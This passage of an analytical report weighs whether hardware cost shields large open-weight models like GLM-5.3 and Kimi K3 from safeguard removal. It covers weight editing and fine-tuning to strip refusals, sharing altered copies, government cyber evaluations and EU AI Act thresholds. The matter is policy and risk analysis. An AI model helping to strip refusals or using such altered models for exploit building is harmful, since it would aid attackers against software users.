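Anthropic has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells access to closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk notes that the report ends with a request that governments test GLM-5.3's successors, and says this can be "genuine concern and convenient at the same time". NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, because it sells the GPUs that run open models. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and NVIDIA's, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models.

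A small group could afford to remove a model's safeguards even if the true cost were twice what Anthropic reported. Anthropic would have a reason to report a low cost if it wanted open models to look dangerous, but Cracken AI spent less on 24 models than Anthropic did on one.

### Less certain at the largest scale

Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tests how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. He writes that removing refusals is "uncertain" at frontier scale, that it can degrade a model, and that it gets harder as models get larger. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

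Hadley cites Hadetskyi and colleagues, but they came to a different conclusion about size. They found that safety training and architecture predicted an edit's effect better than size did. Some models, including Z.ai's earlier GLM 4.7, kept refusing after every edit the team tried, while others lost their refusals in every category. However, the team applied the same treatment to all 24 models, and Anthropic's success with GLM-5.3 suggests that a team spending longer on one model can get further.

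The team only partly succeeded in removing safeguards from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. They wanted it to stop refusing cybersecurity requests but keep its other refusals. On the team's own test, cybersecurity refusals fell from 100% to 7%, and refusals in other categories stayed between 44% and 100%. On prompts from published benchmarks, refusals of cybercrime requests fell only from 88% to 51%. The software detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", so it could have counted evasive or useless answers as compliance.

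Degradation seems to depend on what one measures. MMLU scores changed little across the 24 models, falling by at most 2.8 percentage points. But Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, found changes in behaviour unrelated to refusal. He compared original and altered models from two families on a series of decisions. The altered models in both families used fewer words expressing uncertainty, while their expressed confidence rose in one family and fell in the other. The original models had not refused any of their 10,800 decisions, so the edit did not simply reveal opinions that refusals had hidden.

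Side effects like these probably matter little to someone who wants a few facts, but they could matter more to someone who needs a model to work unsupervised for hours and report its uncertainty accurately.

The hardware needed to remove Kimi K3's safeguards is less certain. Hadley wrote in July, just before Moonshot AI released the weights, that nobody outside the company could say what would remain of the safeguards after people tried to remove them. Anthropic's result came two months later and concerns a model about a quarter of K3's size. Edits to K3's 4-bit experts could also be lost to rounding, as happened to the small updates that Sandha and colleagues merged into 4-bit weights.

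K3 may have few safeguards against hacking to remove. Hadley reports that British and American government testers gave it offensive hacking tasks in July and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

### Crossing the barrier once

Hadley accepts that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for an individual's home hardware. He calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears once someone who can run the model offers it to others.

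The argument is that only one company, university, government or individual with access to the hardware has to alter the model and share the result. Copying the altered weights costs almost nothing, and whoever downloads them needs neither the skill nor the GPU time that went into the alteration. If this is right, the skill and hardware needed to remove safeguards protect the public only until someone shares an altered model.

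Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, even though Z.ai had spent two weeks on safety evaluation and hardening. Hadley says that models with their safeguards removed generally circulate on the same public repositories as the originals.

How much people save by using a model someone else has modified depends on how it was modified. Full fine-tuning of K3 takes at least 560 H100s, but eight B300s can run the result, so a shared copy would save later users a great deal of hardware. Weight editing needs about as much memory as running the model, so anyone who can run an edited GLM-5.3 already has a machine that could have edited it. A shared copy saves them between 600 and 2,200 GPU-hours and the work of learning the method, which is still a large saving for someone without experience, but they need the same hardware to run the model.

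This table compares that hardware for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. An asterisk marks a size calculated from the parameter count.

| Model | Total parameters | Size when run | Hardware that can run it | Approximate rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB, with 4-bit experts | 8 B300s or 8 MI355Xs | $87 an hour for B300s |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 755 GB at 8 bits* | 8 H200s | $28 an hour |
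| GLM-5.3-Flash | 321 billion | 321 GB at 8 bits* | 8 H100s | $22 an hour |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, compressed | 321 billion | 180 GB at 4 bits* | 4 workstation cards | can be owned |

Suppliers' figures for the hardware needed to run K3 vary a good deal. AMD says that eight of its MI355X GPUs, with 288 GiB each, have more than enough memory for the weights. The cloud company Lambda spread one copy over 16 GPUs in two nodes, and NVIDIA's recipes for Kimi K3 call for 16 GB200s or 32 H200s. Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs, according to the cloud company Northflank. The larger set-ups suit a business that serves many customers at once or handles very long texts, but someone running the model for a single user can work with the minimum.

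GLM-5.3 fits on a node of H200s only at 8 bits. The 16-bit version is about 1.51 TB, according to SGLang's guide to the model. vLLM's *GLM 5.2* describes the same limit for GLM-5.2, the previous version.

GLM-5.3-Flash is the only one of the three that an individual could plausibly run on their own hardware without using host memory. Baseten's *GLM-5.3 Flash* describes a set-up with eight H100s, and vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash* describes one with four GPUs in a GB200 server. Helix's *GLM-5.3-Flash on RTX PRO 6000 Part 1* reports running a 4-bit version on four workstation cards at 63.7 tokens a second. Helix's engineers did not consider the software ready for production, but an individual experimenting with it can tolerate more faults than a business.

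### Copies that someone else runs

Users of a hosted service would not need the hardware themselves. Hadley's worst case is a frontier model with its safeguards removed, hosted in a permissive jurisdiction and open to anyone with an account.

Such a service is affordable but takes some work to sustain. Renting a node of H200s for GLM-5.3 around the clock costs about $20,000 a month, and a node of B300s for K3 costs about $63,000. One node can serve many people, so the price per customer could be low, but only if the operator finds enough of them. Advertising for customers also attracts attention from the police and the company that supplies the machines. Hadley wants cloud companies and hosts to make proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Those checks would be most useful against operators who rent. An operator with its own servers in a country that tolerates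 the business would be much harder to stop.

Repositories can also delete altered copies. This makes the copies harder to find, and the largest models are slow to upload again. At 100 megabits a second, uploading K3's 1.56 TB takes about 35 hours. But deletion doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. A repository would also have to decide which copies to delete, and some users, such as Cracken AI, have legitimate uses for a model that refuses less. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's hacking skills can also help defenders.

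Someone who downloads an altered copy also can't be sure what they are getting. Hadley's organisation tested two stripped models, and one complied with every harmful request and the other with 89%. A copy may be worse than the original in ways its maker never tested, or contain changes its maker didn't mention. A careful user would want to test it, which takes time on the same expensive machine but is much less work than starting again from the original weights.

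### Whether a smaller model is enough

The largest model isn't necessarily the most useful one to an attacker. In an assessment published by NIST, the American standards agency, K3 failed in all 41 attempts to build an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 on average. GLM-5.3 has just over a quarter of K3's parameters, but in Anthropic's tests it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly. The two sets of tests may have differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, an attacker who wants to build exploits would have good reason to choose GLM-5.3, which costs a third as much to run as K3.

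GLM-5.3-Flash may be enough for some attacks. In a session that Vonk describes, it turned a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. This was a single success, and Anthropic's security researchers were guiding the model. In another session, the full GLM-5.3 completed a harder task: it found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. Using the smaller model therefore reduces the hardware needed but sacrifices some ability, and how much that matters depends on the target.

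So far there is little sign of the damage these results suggest. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert found nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence that easy removal of safeguards doesn't lead straight to serious attacks, though a month is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have investigators trace it to a particular model. Tracing is especially hard when the attacker runs the model privately, because no provider has a record of the prompts.

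## Do developers and governments count on hardware as protection?

Developers and government testers mostly assume that someone who wants to modify an open-weight model can get the hardware. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested what an adversary with at least a million dollars for GPU time could do with them. American and British testers have since assessed much larger models without listing size among the protections. The main argument that size protects people comes from commentators who favour open models.

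### OpenAI's million-dollar adversary

Hardware was never likely to protect gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, from modification. It has about 120 billion parameters, so full fine-tuning takes about 1.9 TB of memory by the standard count. That requires 24 H100s, which would rent for about $66 an hour at the October 2026 price.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how dangerous gpt-oss could become in skilled hands. It assumes an adversary who understands machine learning, has good software for reinforcement learning, can collect specialised training data, and has a GPU budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This adversary can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

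That budget is ample even for much larger models. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, a million dollars pays for 365,000 hours on H100s, or about three weeks on 700 of them, which is enough for full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 with some memory to spare. The top of the range overlaps with the cost of building a model. The 2.8 million GPU-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $7.7 million at the same price, so a lack of expertise would be the main obstacle for an adversary with that much money.

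The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it did about as well as before on general benchmarks. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking. They gave it a web browser and expert data for the biology training, and 264 capture-the-flag challenges for the hacking training. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

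The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

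The hacking scores hardly changed. The model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 could complete a simulated network attack without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. They were reassuring because the model wasn't very capable even after a well-resourced team had done its best to make it dangerous. The same team could get a much more dangerous result from a stronger model.

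The study probably underestimates the worst case in some ways. The researchers had fairly little training data, gave the model simple tools, and didn't try putting back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, they compared their altered model with unaltered open models from other companies, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was.

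Comparing a new model with what is already available has a more basic weakness. Each model may add only a little risk beyond the previous ones, while a series of releases adds a great deal. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

### Testing Inkling, delaying GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines used a similar comparison for Inkling, which has 952 billion parameters. It ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

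The company also asked whether Inkling's accessibility, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is the closest any of the three developers came to considering hardware, since the same reasoning implies that a model that is hard to run should be somewhat safer. But customers could fine-tune Inkling on Tinker as soon as it came out, so the company could hardly rely on the model's size to keep people from changing it.

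The order of release also suggests that size wasn't the deciding factor. Axios reported that the full Inkling weights were available at launch in mid-July, while the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, were delayed for testing. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* lists Inkling-Small at 276 billion parameters. Both sets of weights were available by the end of July.

Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, which it announced on 14 August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.ai also reserved the most sensitive exploit features for such partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

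Such a restriction ends once the weights are public, so the delay mainly helped by giving defenders time. At launch, Z.ai published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and the projects' maintainers could start fixing them before the weights came out.

Two weeks is a short time for that. In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities with it. Those defenders had more than four months before the GLM-5.3 weights appeared, but many other organisations had no access to Mythos.

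Within days of the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but its researchers had held the same view of adversaries a year earlier, when they were considering their own model.

### What government testers have concluded

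In July 2024, the month Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The largest open models have since become about seven times as big and far more capable.

Recent official statements are blunter about the limits of safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models for the government. It found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, better than other Chinese open models. But CAISI (2026) added that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards "regardless of their robustness". It made no exception for large models, although GLM-5.2 has 744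 billion parameters and needs a whole node of H200s even at 8 bits.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested Kimi K3 and published their first results four days before the weights were due. They again based their reassurance on the limits of the model's ability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

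The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The test used a simulated network with no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack. Neither agency treated the size of the weights, 1.56 TB, as a reason for less concern.

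Open-weight models' limited hacking ability doesn't protect anyone for long. In 2025, AISI estimated that these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in hacking. In 2026, it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and found a smaller gap. Blanco reports that by September, CAISI had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking and put it about four months behind the American frontier.

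The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, jointly warned in June that AI was making cyber threats faster and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict AI's cyber abilities to well-meaning users. That is his interpretation, but it fits the warning's emphasis on preparing defenders.

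Governments do treat hardware as a means of control in other areas, through limits on chip exports and proposals to identify cloud customers. These measures mainly concern the much larger amounts of computing that frontier developers use.

### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act also bases some duties on computing power. It regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the passage quoted by PYMNTS. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.

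As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a modification as significant if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, so someone would have to train it on roughly 15 trillion more to reach that threshold. A small fine-tuning job of a million tokens would use one fifteen-millionth of that amount. Training on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $73 million at Tinker's July price for Kimi K2.6, a model of similar size.

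Developers don't always publish how much computation they used. For such cases there are fixed lines at a third of 10²³ operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists both figures. This table compares them with full fine-tuning jobs, using the formula of six operations per active parameter and token:

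| Job | Operations | Share of the lower line | Share of the systemic-risk line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, one million tokens | 6.2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.002% | 0.00002% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, one million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.007% | 0.00007% |
| Hermes 3 (Llama, 1.56 billion tokens) | 3.8 × 10²¹ | 11% | 0.1% |
| Hermes 4 (Llama, 56 billion tokens) | 1.4 × 10²³ | 408% | 4% |

Even Hermes 4 would not count as a new model under the one-third rule. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B. A third of that is more than 90 times the computation used for Hermes 4.

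The rule measures computation, but the main obstacle to modifying the largest models is memory. Fine-tuning every parameter of Kimi K3 on a million tokens would fill the memory of 560 H100s, yet use less than a five-millionth of the computation set as the systemic-risk threshold. Weight editing involves no training run.

The Commission could still decide that a change that takes little computation is significant. The law firm CMS describes the effect on the model as the core test and the one-third figure as only indicative (CMS's *General-purpose AI models*). The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission judges significance case by case. Removing the safeguards of a highly capable model could plausibly change its systemic risk, regardless of how much computation that takes.

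Anyone who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and meet all the Act's duties for such models. For other models, the modifier's duties cover only the change itself, such as documenting it and summarising the new training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

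The high threshold is sensible for deciding who has to document and assess a model, because a low one would burden thousands of small companies that adapt open models for ordinary work. But the rule offers little protection against someone who alters a model privately, since that person is unlikely to notify anyone.

### Whether size excludes the people who matter

Nathan Lambert, who supports open models, argued in April 2026 that size still provides some protection. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, and people were worried about an open model with the same abilities. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects, he guessed that such a model might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 H100s, costing about $10,000 a day.

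Far more people can download a model of that size than can run it. Lambert expected it to give the best attackers better tools but not to give "every teenager connected to the internet" a devastating weapon. On this view, a very large open model is free to copy, but most individuals can't afford to use it.

The general point is sound, but the estimate was soon outdated. In Anthropic's tests five months later, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, with less than a tenth of the parameters Lambert had guessed. A node of H200s that can run it rents for about $670 a day, a fifteenth of Lambert's figure. Hardware costs keep people from using a dangerous ability only until a smaller model has it.

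Hardware can also limit how many attacks a poorly funded group carries out with a large model, even after the model has lost its safeguards. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their altered gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker with one node can make only a few such attempts at a time, far fewer than an attacker with a hundred nodes. Repeated attempts also make an attacker more likely to be noticed on someone else's network.

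The opposing argument is that hardware doesn't exclude the people likely to do the most damage. OpenAI's researchers expected most catastrophic harm from hacking to come from advanced groups that use AI to expand their operations. Such groups can often afford the hardware. A criminal gang that steals $1 million could pay for about 16 months' rental of the eight B300s needed to run Kimi K3, and a state agency may already own suitable hardware.

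This second argument is stronger for hacking. Experienced attackers can afford a node and have the skill to use what the model gives them, while a teenager who can't afford $670 a day probably lacks that skill too.

It is less clear whether hardware protects against biological misuse. OpenAI's "High" level for biology concerns models that could help novices create known biological threats. Many novices have no GPUs and wouldn't know how to set up a rented node, so a model's size might keep some of the people OpenAI worries about most from modifying it. This protection would end if someone with the hardware offered them access to an altered model.

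### What a lack of reported attacks can show

In early October, when nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, Lambert went further and said he thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the Mythos weights had leaked. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

Later that month, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people called "Black October", included flaws in the software-development platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software.

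The wave of disclosures doesn't settle the matter. Each disclosure shows that somebody, who may well have been a defender, found a flaw, but not whether an open model helped or whether an attacker found the flaw first.

Finding a flaw is also only one part of an attack. Lambert gives the example of Epoch AI, a research organisation that used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal with the same exploit would still need to get victims to visit the site. Steps like this may explain some of the delay between a new ability and visible harm.

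One objection to Lambert's October claim is that, as Blanco points out, some attacks go unattributed. Blanco also reports Lambert's observation that public information links most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. But we would expect this even if attackers used open and closed models equally, because the companies that run closed models can detect misuse and publish reports about it.

Whether the lack of reports is good evidence that no attacks happened depends on how often investigators would trace one. Suppose, for illustration, that they had a one-in-five chance of publicly linking any given attack to GLM-5.3 within the first month or so. A single attack would then go unreported 80% of the time, but ten independent attacks would all go unreported only 11% of the time. On that assumption, the lack of reports by early October is fairly good evidence against many serious attacks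 using GLM-5.3, but very weak evidence against one or two.
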